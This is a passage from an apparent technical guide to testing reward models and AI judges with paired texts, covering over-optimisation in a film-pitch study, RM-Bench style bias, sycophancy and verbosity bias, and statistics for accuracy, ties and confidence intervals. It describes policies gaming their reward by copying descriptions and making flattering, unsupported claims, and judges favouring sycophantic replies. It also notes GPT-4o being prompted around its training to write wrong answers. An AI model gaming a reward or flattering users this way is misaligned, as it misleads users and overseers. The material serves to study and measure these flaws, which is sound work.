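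The other entries fit this explanation. If we leave out the entailment-trained policy, the precision scorer and the raters rank the remaining three in the same order. If we instead leave out the personalisation-trained policy, the appeal scorer and the raters agree on the order of the remaining three. We would expect this if each scorer were roughly right about ordinary pitches and wrong about those of one heavily optimised policy. But three policies can easily fall in the same order by chance, and several of the human averages differ by less than their stated uncertainty of 0.05 to 0.07.

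For personalisation, the scorer ranks all four policies in the same order as the raters, but the sizes of the differences don't match. The scorer's highest and lowest scores are 10.46 points apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large between two pitches for the same user and film means a probability of more than 99.9% that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The raters gave the same two policies 3.96 and 3.92, which is no clear difference. Ratings on a five-point scale can understate a preference that a direct comparison would reveal, but that could hardly explain a mismatch this large.

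Similarly, the personalisation-trained policy's appeal score was 2.57 points higher than the appeal-trained policy's, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the raters rated it 0.38 points lower. They rated the appeal-trained policy highest, but only 0.04 points above the policy trained on preference relevance, even though its appeal score was more than 5 points higher.

### Copied plots and flattering claims

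The published example pitches come from P4LM and the supervised model, not from the four single-reward policies, so the causes of the mismatch must partly be inferred. P4LM's pitch for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine*, for example, repeats most of the film description almost word for word between an opening and a closing line of praise. Jeong and colleagues think the policy probably learned this from the precision reward, which favours copying for the reasons given under factual consistency.

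A likely explanation for the low human rating for precision is that the copied text raised the entailment score enough to offset unsupported claims elsewhere. Copying alone can't explain the rating, because a copied plot does come from the description. P4LM's pitch for *Frozen* shows how this could happen. It repeats the plot but also praises the film's "strong character development", although the description mentions criticism of its underdeveloped characters. Jeong and colleagues chose this example because its precision and personalisation scores were much higher than those of the supervised model's pitch. A rater asked whether *all* the information comes from the description could reasonably mark the pitch down for the claim about character development alone.

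The Wolverine pitch has a similar problem. The user dislikes predictable films, and the pitch calls this one "not predictable or formulaic", although, according to the description, critics found the story clichéd. Jeong and colleagues count this as a preference that P4LM addressed successfully. A personalisation scorer encourages this kind of false reassurance if it rewards a pitch for mentioning what the user wants, whether or not the film offers it.

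The description in the *Terminator 2* example wrongly says that a human soldier travels back in time to protect John Connor. In the film, his protector is a cyborg. P4LM follows the description and identifies the soldier as Kyle Reese, who protects John's mother, Sarah, in the first film. The supervised model gets the protector right, which contradicts the description. The entailment scorer and the raters both checked pitches against the description, so neither could reward the correct version.

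### Two qualities in one pair

The appeal mismatch probably comes from how Jeong and colleagues made the personalisation pairs, though this is an inference from their prompts and they did not test it. For the tailored version, they asked for a pitch that was more convincing *to the user*, so the chosen text both fit the user better and was a stronger sales pitch. To compare two tailored pitches, they asked a language model which was more personalised, but then told it to explain which was "more customized and convincing". The simpler pairs have the same flaw, because a film description isn't written to convince anybody.

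A scorer could therefore rank many of these pairs correctly by scoring the more insistent pitch higher. A policy trained on this scorer would learn to write insistently, and the appeal scorer, which was trained on a language model's judgments of what is convincing, would also give that writing high scores. Jeong and colleagues instead suggest that the two scores are linked because a pitch tailored to someone's tastes may be inherently appealing. But in that case the raters, who saw the user's profile, should also have found those pitches more appealing.

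The prompts explain why the two scores rose together better than they explain why people disliked the result. They can explain the dislike only if the language model's standard for a convincing pitch also differs from the raters', at least for extreme examples. The raters may have found the pitches pushy or repetitive. The question they answered also combined fluency and persuasiveness, so awkward writing could have lowered the rating of a persuasive pitch.

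Jeong and colleagues recommend training on several rewards at once, so that each limits over-optimisation of the others. This could reduce plot copying, because a copied description should score poorly for appeal. It helps less when two scorers share a bias. When Jeong and colleagues gave appeal more weight in the combined reward, the personalisation score also rose, so combining these two scorers does little to limit over-optimisation of either. The published human ratings cover only the single-reward policies, so they can't show whether people preferred the combination.

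Better pairs would set the two qualities against each other. For the viewer who wants a short sea story, one text could be tailored but flat:

> You wanted a sea story short enough for a weeknight. This film is set at sea and lasts 94 minutes.

The other could be livelier but ignore the request:

> A letter from a missing brother sends a retired lighthouse keeper sailing north, and she is not alone on board.

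Both texts have 20 words, and the description supports both. A personalisation scorer should rate the first text higher, while an appeal scorer that has no information about the viewer should rate the second higher if human readers prefer it. If both scorers consistently rate the lively text higher in pairs like this, the personalisation scorer is probably measuring salesmanship. A tester could run this check before training a policy on either score.

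## Style, length and format: pairs where the score should not follow the surface

A tester can use two kinds of pairs to check whether a scorer rewards length or tidy formatting instead of accuracy, personal fit or appeal. The first kind has two texts with the same substance that differ only in style, length or format. The second pairs a correct but plain text with a wrong one that looks better.

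The right result depends on the pair. Suppose two replies use the same words, but one adds Markdown, the symbols that chat programs turn into headings, bold type and bullet points. If the formatting doesn't matter for the task, the two scores should be equal, as for any invariance pair. If readers might reasonably care about it, as they often do about lists, the scorer should rate the formatted reply higher about as often as people prefer it. If the formatted reply also contains an error that the plain one doesn't, the scorer should rate the plain one higher.

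### Nine comparisons from one question

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sets style against correctness on 1,327 questions covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each question has a correct and an incorrect reply. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and, under a prompt designed to get around its training, a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the paper pairs correct and incorrect solutions sampled from GPT-4o. For safety, the incorrect reply is either a needless refusal or a harmful answer. The harmful answers come from a different model, so their style could make them recognisable.

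The error in an incorrect reply can be as small as one word. One correct reply explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect version changes "superposition" to "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct reply 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. A longer incorrect reply, which adds a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 54% chance that people would prefer the longer, incorrect reply to the correct one.

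GPT-4o tends to write detailed replies with plenty of Markdown. To vary the style, Liu, Yao and colleagues had it strip the Markdown from each reply, then summarise the result. This gives three versions of the correct reply and three of the incorrect one, which makes nine comparisons. The table shows these comparisons for a hypothetical scorer that gives every reply 1 point, adds 0.5 if it is correct, and adds 1 for each step up in style. Each cell contains the correct reply's score minus the incorrect reply's.

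| | Incorrect, concise (1.0) | Incorrect, detailed (2.0) | Incorrect, Markdown (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise (1.5)** | +0.5 (normal) | −0.5 (hard) | −1.5 (hard) |
| **Correct, detailed (2.5)** | +1.5 (easy) | +0.5 (normal) | −0.5 (hard) |
| **Correct, Markdown (3.5)** | +2.5 (easy) | +1.5 (easy) | +0.5 (normal) |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells where the correct reply has the richer style. Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the cells where the incorrect reply has the richer style. The invented scorer favors correct replies but gives style more weight, so it gets 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

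Its overall average is 67%, the same as for a scorer that ignores style and ranks two thirds of the pairs correctly in every cell. A scorer that rewards only length would also get 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones, but about 50% on normal ones, where length is little help. The three averages show differences between these scorers that the overall average hides.

A scorer can have high hard accuracy and still reward style. If each step up in style added 0.2 points instead of 1, the invented scorer would pass all nine comparisons, because even two steps would add less than the 0.5 points for being correct. Hard accuracy shows whether style outweighs a particular kind of error. To see whether style affects the score at all, a tester can compare the scores of the three correct versions.

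Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the rewriting seems to have changed more than style. In the safety items, removing the Markdown cut the average correct reply from 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols could hardly make up more than half of a text, so GPT-4o probably removed content too. In the chat items, the incorrect replies are longer than the correct ones even when the styles match, averaging 489 tokens against 423 in the Markdown versions. A scorer that prefers longer replies therefore does worse in some of the normal comparisons too.

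### Scores at launch and since

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, at 70.1%, but ranked only 46.6% of hard comparisons correctly. On hard math comparisons, its accuracy was 28.4%, far below chance.

Later reward models do better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, list an average of 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose developers trained the series on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) gives 76.6% for RM-R1-7B, a generative reward model that reasons before reaching a verdict.

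| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The newer Skywork model is much better on hard comparisons, but its accuracy still falls about 22 points from easy to hard, compared with 42 for the older one. SOLAR, a chat model from the 2024 tests, has the opposite bias. It did better when the correct reply was the plainer one, so its hard accuracy of 69.4% is partly due to favoring short or plain text. The newer Skywork model has almost the same hard accuracy but is clearly the better scorer, because its normal accuracy is higher.

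Hard scores from different papers may also not be directly comparable. InternLM2-7B-Reward got 45.1% at launch, but *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.25% for it. Most of the difference comes from the averaging. The official method weights the four areas equally, whereas *BiasReducer* weights every question equally, so safety makes up a third of the total. If each area had equal weight, the model's *BiasReducer* average would be 46.9%.

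The weighting matters so much because the safety pairs are far easier. Across five reward models, Liu, Miao and colleagues found an average hard accuracy of 84.7% on safety and 26.1% on chat. The difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is large enough to outweigh the effect of a few bullet points on the score, but a single wrong word in a chat answer is often too small a difference.

### When people like the style too

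RM-Bench avoids the question of how much people like lists or long answers, because one reply in each pair is wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed that question for five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Each pair consists of a base reply and a version that exaggerates one feature. For example, the jargon version of a sentence about exercise and blood pressure mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". To limit side effects, they used the double rewriting from *RATE*.

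They made 100 pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They then calculated two rates:

skew = pairs in which the scorer prefers the exaggerated text / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the scorer disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

Skew should match the rate at which people prefer the exaggerated text, which may be well above or below 50%. Miscalibration should be zero. A scorer can meet the target for skew and still be miscalibrated, because the scorer and a group of readers could each prefer the exaggerated text in half of the pairs but choose different halves.

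The reward models preferred the exaggerated text in more than 60% of cases. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The results for lists show why the human rate is a better target than no preference. The models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, which would be a severe bias if the target were no preference. People usually preferred the list too, so the models disagreed with them in only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature.

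As generative judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic reply about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The reward models picked it slightly less often than people did.

The way the study counts ties probably overstates the disagreement. The human judges could call a pair a tie, but the formula counts anything other than a majority for the exaggerated text as a preference for the base text. A scalar reward model almost never gives two texts the same score, so if the judges see no difference and the model scores the exaggerated text slightly higher, the pair counts as a disagreement.

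Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with people's choices and with a reward model's. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features that the reward model favoured.

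The bias may have started in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train the reward models, a structured reply was chosen over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and a reply with jargon was chosen over one without it 54.4% of the time. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which the longer reply was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A mild tendency like this can be harmless in the data, since longer replies may often be more complete, but still become a strong preference in the reward model.

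### Retraining on exaggerated replies

To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither reply showed the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to exaggerate the feature and left the chosen reply unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs together with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy.

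Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. With only 100 pairs per feature, changes of 4 or 5 points could also be noise. Still, one would expect these pairs to cause overcorrection, because the exaggerated text is always the rejected one. A reward model can learn from them that lists are bad, even though the same study found that people like lists. Adding pairs where the better reply has the feature would teach the model that the feature alone doesn't determine which reply is better.

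### Removing the format signal

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used invariance pairs to find where a reward model encodes formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 replies in Markdown and then removed the markup without rewording them. A program checked that the plain versions contained no markup, and a manual check of 50 pairs found no change in content. Because the words stay the same, these pairs isolate formatting better than RM-Bench's rewrites do.

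Sun and colleagues then ran both versions through the reward model and split its internal activity into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each state of a network with a small number of active features. They looked for features that were consistently more active for the Markdown version:

feature score = average difference between the versions / variance of that difference

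with both quantities first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ten features with the highest scores became the targets. Whenever the reward model scored a text, Sun and colleagues set these features to zero, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Most of the top candidates were in the first few layers, which process surface details such as the asterisks around bold text.

Across six reward models, hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points and easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The fall is a good sign, because some correct rankings in easy comparisons had come from a preference for formatting. Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, so the models could still judge content about as well as before.

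Accuracy on hard comparisons shouldn't be the only goal. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text directly from the model's internal states. This mostly replaced Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's preference for formatting with a dislike of it. The model then got 81.5% on hard comparisons, above even the newer Skywork model, but 20.8% on easy ones and 54.0% on normal ones.

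The approach may extend beyond formatting. In another test, Sun and colleagues added small marks of politeness to the rejected replies, and Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. With their method, accuracy was 66.0%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's performance on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, then retrained the model with different weights on the pairs. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, which reduced the gap between them from 45 points to 17. They used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so these gains are weaker evidence about style bias in other texts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

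### Votes for the shorter reply

Every test so far relies on rewritten text. Liu, Miao and colleagues instead built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 unedited pairs of replies in Chatbot Arena's voting records. They chose pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter reply, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

Five reward models agreed with the votes in 32.8% of these pairs on average, with a range from 20.3% for RM-Mistral-7B to 50.7% for InternLM2-7B-Reward. The low scores suggest that the style bias in RM-Bench does not come only from GPT-4o's rewriting.

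Selecting pairs this way also makes the scores look worse. If people usually vote for the longer reply, a set containing only the exceptions will include an unusually large share of careless or idiosyncratic votes, so even an excellent scorer would fall short of 100%. A scorer that always picked the shorter reply would get every pair right, so the test also needs a set in which people voted for the longer one.

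Liu, Miao and colleagues raised the average to 50.8% by adjusting each reward model's final layer to depend less on features such as length and confidence. They limited how much each adjustment could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, which guards against reversing the bias.

### A phrase that suits one context and not another

Style should sometimes affect the score. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English counterpart many readers regard as a sign of machine-written text. In five commercial models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts, the construction appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in a collection of human texts.

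The construction also has a proper use when it corrects something the reader might believe. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the processor and seen no improvement. The same wording rejects an idea nobody held if nobody has mentioned the processor, and it repeats a point if the answer has already ruled the processor out.

Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses by whether the context called for the correction. They classed 45.9% as useful, 52.8% as optional (correct but unnecessary) and 1.3% (four uses) as defective. Of the 33 uses in the human texts, 63.6% were useful. A test for errors would therefore miss almost all of the models' poor uses of the phrase, and a rule against it would remove nearly as many useful cases as unnecessary ones.

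The test compared each original answer, which rejected X before stating Y, with one version that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and another that kept only Y. Where the correction was optional, three of five reward models still preferred the original order to the reversed one in 68 to 77% of untied pairs. A fourth preferred the original order less strongly, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed order. Reversing the order is a fairer test of style than deleting X because it keeps both halves of the contrast, while deletion also removes information.

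Two generative judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, scored the same comparisons on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. When nothing in the context suggested X, Claude gave the original an average of 0.63 against the version with only Y, while GPT was close to neutral at 0.52. The more revealing measure is

sensitivity to context = average preference where the correction is useful − average preference where nothing suggested X

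For both judges, this was within 0.005 of zero, so they favored the phrase just as much where it had no purpose. For example, a comment on Lionel Messi's World Cup title denies that he won it merely "because he finally won", although nobody had claimed this. One judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" and still preferred it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the labels for useful and optional uses, subject to a later audit. So it could apparently tell them apart when it answered specific questions about the context, but the distinction didn't affect which answer it preferred overall, which is another reason to give judges narrow questions.

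For features like this, a tester can keep the two wordings and change the context, as in the test with the patient and the doctor. Suppose one pitch begins "Cold Lantern is not a horror film, but a quiet sea story" and the other begins "Cold Lantern is a quiet sea story". The first opening answers the question of a viewer who has asked whether the film is frightening, but it raises a new worry for a viewer who only wanted something short for a weeknight. The first pitch should therefore score higher relative to the second when the viewer has asked about frightening content.

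The same design works for lists, which suit a recipe better than a letter of condolence, and for long answers, which suit a request for detail better than a request for one sentence. The tester still needs people's choices in each context to know how much the score should change. Peng and colleagues judged the Mandarin phrase by linguistic criteria and did not ask readers, who may mind an unnecessary correction less than the criteria imply.

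## Turning scores into a result: accuracy, margins and causal effects

A pair test gives two scores, or one verdict, for each pair. The same scores can produce different percentages, depending on how the tester counts them. A percentage alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to chance or which feature of the texts affected the scores.

### Ties

Basic ranking accuracy counts ties as failures, and ties are common when a generative judge grades texts from 1 to 10. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies this rule to RewardBench 2, where a judge passes only if it grades the correct reply higher than every other reply. The rule makes sense if the scorer has to choose a reply, but it puts a scorer that guesses and sometimes ties below the usual chance level.

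*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for generated video on pairs in which one clip is an altered or weaker version of the other. With ties counted as failures, LiFT's accuracy was 19.5%. It tied on 61% of pairs and was right on about half of the rest, so it was close to guessing and showed no clear preference for the worse clips. VisionReward tied on 21% of pairs. Leaving ties out raised its average accuracy from 58.0% to 71.3% and moved it from seventh to second among nine reward models.

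Leaving ties out can inflate the accuracy of a scorer that ties on the hard pairs. *SESSE* (2026) describes a judging method that counts votes for each reply and declares a tie when the votes are equal. With Gemini Flash Lite, an ordinary judge was right on 88.0% of the RewardBench pairs that the voting method could decide, but on only 67.9% of the pairs where the voting method tied. It tied on just 26 of 1,000 pairs. With Qwen2-VL-7B, which produced 213 ties, the difference was only 3 percentage points.

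A third option is to give half credit for a tie, which keeps chance at 50% and would put VisionReward at about 68.5%. Whichever rule the tester picks, the tie rate should appear next to the accuracy. It also helps explain some improvements, because averaging several calls can raise strict accuracy partly by making the grades finer. For example, if a judge gives two replies 8 and 8 on one call and 8 and 7 on the next, the averages are 8.0 and 7.5, and the tie disappears.

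For an invariance pair, a tie is the right answer. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a version of accuracy that gives credit for both correctly ranked pairs and correctly predicted ties. A scalar model needs some tolerance to predict ties, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) counts a gap smaller than a set value as a tie. That value has to suit the scorer's scale, since a gap of 0.1 is large on a scale from 0 to 1 and tiny on a scale from −20 to 20.

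RewardBench 2 avoids choosing a tolerance in its Ties subset, which has 102 prompts with several right answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.8 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The right answers differ by 0.2 and both beat "brown" by at least 1.8, so the scorer passes both checks. If "green" scored 1.5 instead, the scorer would pass the first check but fail the second, because the right answers would differ by 1.5 and "green" would beat "brown" by only 0.5.

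### Both orders for a generative judge

Only judges that read both texts in one prompt can favor whichever text comes first. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the replies and averages three runs, which stops this preference from helping or hurting the chosen texts on average. But shuffling doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. To find those, the tester has to run every pair in both orders.

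Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders. It picks the chosen text both times in 150 pairs, the rejected text both times in 20, and a different text each time in the other 30. Its accuracy over all 400 verdicts is 82.5%, but it is right in both orders for only 75% of pairs. If the judge picked the text shown first both times in 27 of the 30 inconsistent pairs, position is the likely cause. If it picked the text shown first in 15 and the text shown second in 15, its verdicts may vary from run to run.

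Pairs of identical texts are another check. Li and colleagues included such pairs as controls for their human raters, who correctly called all 64 ties. A judge that must choose between identical texts should pick each position about equally often.

Scores can also vary randomly when the order stays fixed. *evalci* (2026) notes that a model's scores on two runs of the same evaluation can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Under that assumption, repeats can cut the variance by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

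If the judge gives its verdict without writing an explanation first, the tester can use the probability it assigns to the right letter instead of sampling a verdict. This removes the variation between runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, just to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

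### Margins, and one right answer against three

Two scorers can each get 170 of 200 pairs right and still differ greatly in the size of their errors. If one scores the rejected text 0.1 points higher in each of its 30 failures, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 52% probability that the rejected text is better. If the other scores it 3.0 points higher, the probability is 95%, and its errors will be much harder for any other signal to outweigh.

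A few large margins can raise the average even when most margins are close to zero. If 190 margins are 0.1 and ten are 20.0, the average is about 1.1 but the median is 0.1. The median and the share of margins near zero describe such a scorer better. To compare scorers with different scales, the tester can divide each scorer's margins by their standard deviation. Converting margins into Bradley–Terry probabilities also puts them on a common scale, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on each scorer's calibration.

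RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, sets one correct reply against three wrong ones, partly because this lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25% and leaves a wider gap between guessing and a good scorer. The tester should count each question once, not as three separate pairs, because all three comparisons use the same correct reply. If that reply gets an unusually low score, the scorer may get all three wrong.

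Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, by having it pick the best reply and by having it rate the replies one by one, and reported the better result. This slightly favours judges over scalar models, which were tested only once, because the better of two noisy results tends to be too high.

### An interval for 170 out of 200

A scorer that ranks 170 of 200 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 85% on those pairs. To estimate its accuracy on other pairs made in the same way, the tester needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of pairs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

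centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))

For p = 0.85 and n = 200, the centre is 0.843 and the half-width is 0.049, so the interval runs from about 79% to 89%. If testers repeated this many times with fresh pairs, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true accuracy.

Miller recommends the simpler formula p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 80% to 90% here. It is unreliable in small tests. For a scorer that gets 20 out of 20 pairs right, it gives 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

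Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests with known true accuracy to measure the problem. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The choice hardly matters for 200 pairs, but it matters more when testers split results by type of error, as they often do, because each group may then have only 20 or 30 pairs.

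### Two hundred pairs from twenty sources

Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the tester made the 200 pairs by planting ten errors in each of 20 articles. If one article is about an unfamiliar subject, the scorer may fail most of that article's pairs for the same reason. Because the 200 results come from only 20 articles, a different set of articles could have given a noticeably different accuracy.

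Miller's correction adds the connection between results from the same source to the usual standard error, SE:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

Here s is 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a wrong one. The sum covers every two different pairs i and j from the same source, counted in both orders. When the scorer tends to pass or fail a source's pairs together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With m pairs per source and a correlation ρ between their results, the clustered standard error is about SE · √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so the test gives about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. The table uses that number as the sample size in the Wilson formula, which gives an approximate interval.

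| Correlation within an article | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% interval for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 79% to 89% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 77% to 91% |
| 0.3 | 54 | 73% to 92% |
| 1 | 20 | 64% to 95% |

These correlations are invented, but real ones can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the correction varies between tests, the tester has to calculate it from the results.

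Other repeated measurements, such as verdicts on one pair in both orders or five paraphrases of one prompt, are not independent either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. In the article test, the equivalent is to draw 20 articles at random, with repeats allowed, keep all ten pairs from each, and recalculate the accuracy. The spread of results over thousands of draws gives an interval for the accuracy.

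No correction works perfectly with so few sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were also too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage across test sizes. Making one pair from each of 200 articles is better because it prevents the problem. This doesn't increase the number of texts to score, but the tester has to find more articles.

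### Comparing scorers on the same pairs

Suppose scorer A gets 170 of 200 pairs right and scorer B gets 158, or 79%. If the tester treats these as separate experiments, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −1.5 to 13.5 points, so B could be just as good. But both scorers ranked the same pairs, and the tester can look at where they disagreed:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
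| **A right** | 152 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 24 |

The 176 pairs that both scorers got right or both got wrong don't show which scorer is better. On the other 24, A was right 18 times and B 6 times. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right on any of these 24, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The paired interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points.

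Comparing two scorers pair by pair gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. They tend to get the same pairs wrong, so much of the random variation from the choice of pairs affects both scores and cancels out. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data. The comparison does require each scorer's result on every pair, which papers that publish only averages don't provide.

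The 24 disagreements also have to be independent. If ten of A's 18 wins came from a single article, A may be better only on that article's subject. The tester can then calculate the difference between A and B within each article and test those 20 differences instead.

Comparing more scorers produces more false positives. Twenty scorers make 190 pairs, and if all the scorers were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) addresses this with one statistical model that covers all the scorers, the questions and their clusters. He applied it to six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which language model ranks higher are sound only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons.

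### Confidence that falls without a flip

A paired test can also compare one scorer's results before and after a change to the texts. When an edit should not affect which reply is better, a drop in the margin can show a problem that counting flipped preferences would miss. Suppose the chosen text leads by 2.0 points in every pair, and adding typing errors to the prompt cuts that lead to 0.4. No preference flips and accuracy stays at 100%, but the probability the scorer gives to the chosen text being better falls from 88% to 60%. A slightly stronger disturbance could reverse many of the rankings.

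*Reward Auditor*, from December 2025, is a method for detecting such losses. It works in four steps:

1. For each pair, calculate the scorer's confidence in the chosen text, sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), before and after the change.
2. Subtract the second confidence from the first, so that a positive number means a loss.
3. Divide the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses to get the effect size.
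4. Flip the sign of each loss at random, recalculate the test statistic, and repeat many times to see how often chance alone gives a result at least as large as the real one.

The fourth step is a permutation test. If the change had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be interchangeable, so swapping them at random shows how large a result chance alone can produce. If c of B random repetitions match or exceed the real result, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). For example, 49 out of 9,999 gives 0.005. The losses don't need to follow a bell curve. *Reward Auditor* counts a scorer as unsuitable only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a limit set by the tester, because with enough data even a trivial loss can be statistically significant.

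The study applied ten kinds of change to pairs from RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets style against correctness. Five affect the prompt, including typing errors and an irrelevant web link, and five affect the replies, including synonyms, Markdown and translation into another language. To limit false alarms, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, and so on. It flags the largest p-value that falls within its limit and every smaller one. *Reward Auditor* relaxes these limits for whichever group, prompt changes or reply changes, seems to contain more real effects.

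On the chat questions, translation significantly reduced confidence for 22 of the 26 scorers, and synonyms reduced it for 20. Some of this drop may be justified, because replacing the one word that made a reply wrong with a synonym can make the error less clear, and lower confidence on text in other languages is reasonable for a scorer trained mostly on English.

*Reward Auditor* tests only for drops in a scorer's confidence in the correct replies. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has an effect size of −0.489 for Markdown, which means its confidence in those replies tended to rise. *Reward Auditor* doesn't flag this rise, even though the rise also shows that formatting affects the scorer. A tester who wants the scorer to ignore formatting needs a test that detects changes in both directions.

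The effect size is also easy to misread. If confidence falls by an average of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 1 point, the effect size is 1.0, the same as for an average fall of 20 points with a standard deviation of 20. A report should therefore also give the average loss in percentage points. Counting flips is still useful because gains in some pairs can cancel losses in others and leave the average unchanged.

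### Rewriting twice to isolate one feature

A drop in confidence shows that an edit affected the scorer, but not which part of the edit was responsible. *RATE*, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, uses its double rewriting to measure how much one attribute changes the score. The estimated effect is the average over all texts of

r(rewrite with the attribute) − r(rewrite without it)

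The calculation uses only the scores of the two rewrites. If the original has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the calculation is the second score minus the first. If the original lacks the attribute, the calculation is the first score minus the second.

In one example from the paper, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review starts with "It" and is full of typing errors. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great" and, without being asked, corrected the spelling.

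| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
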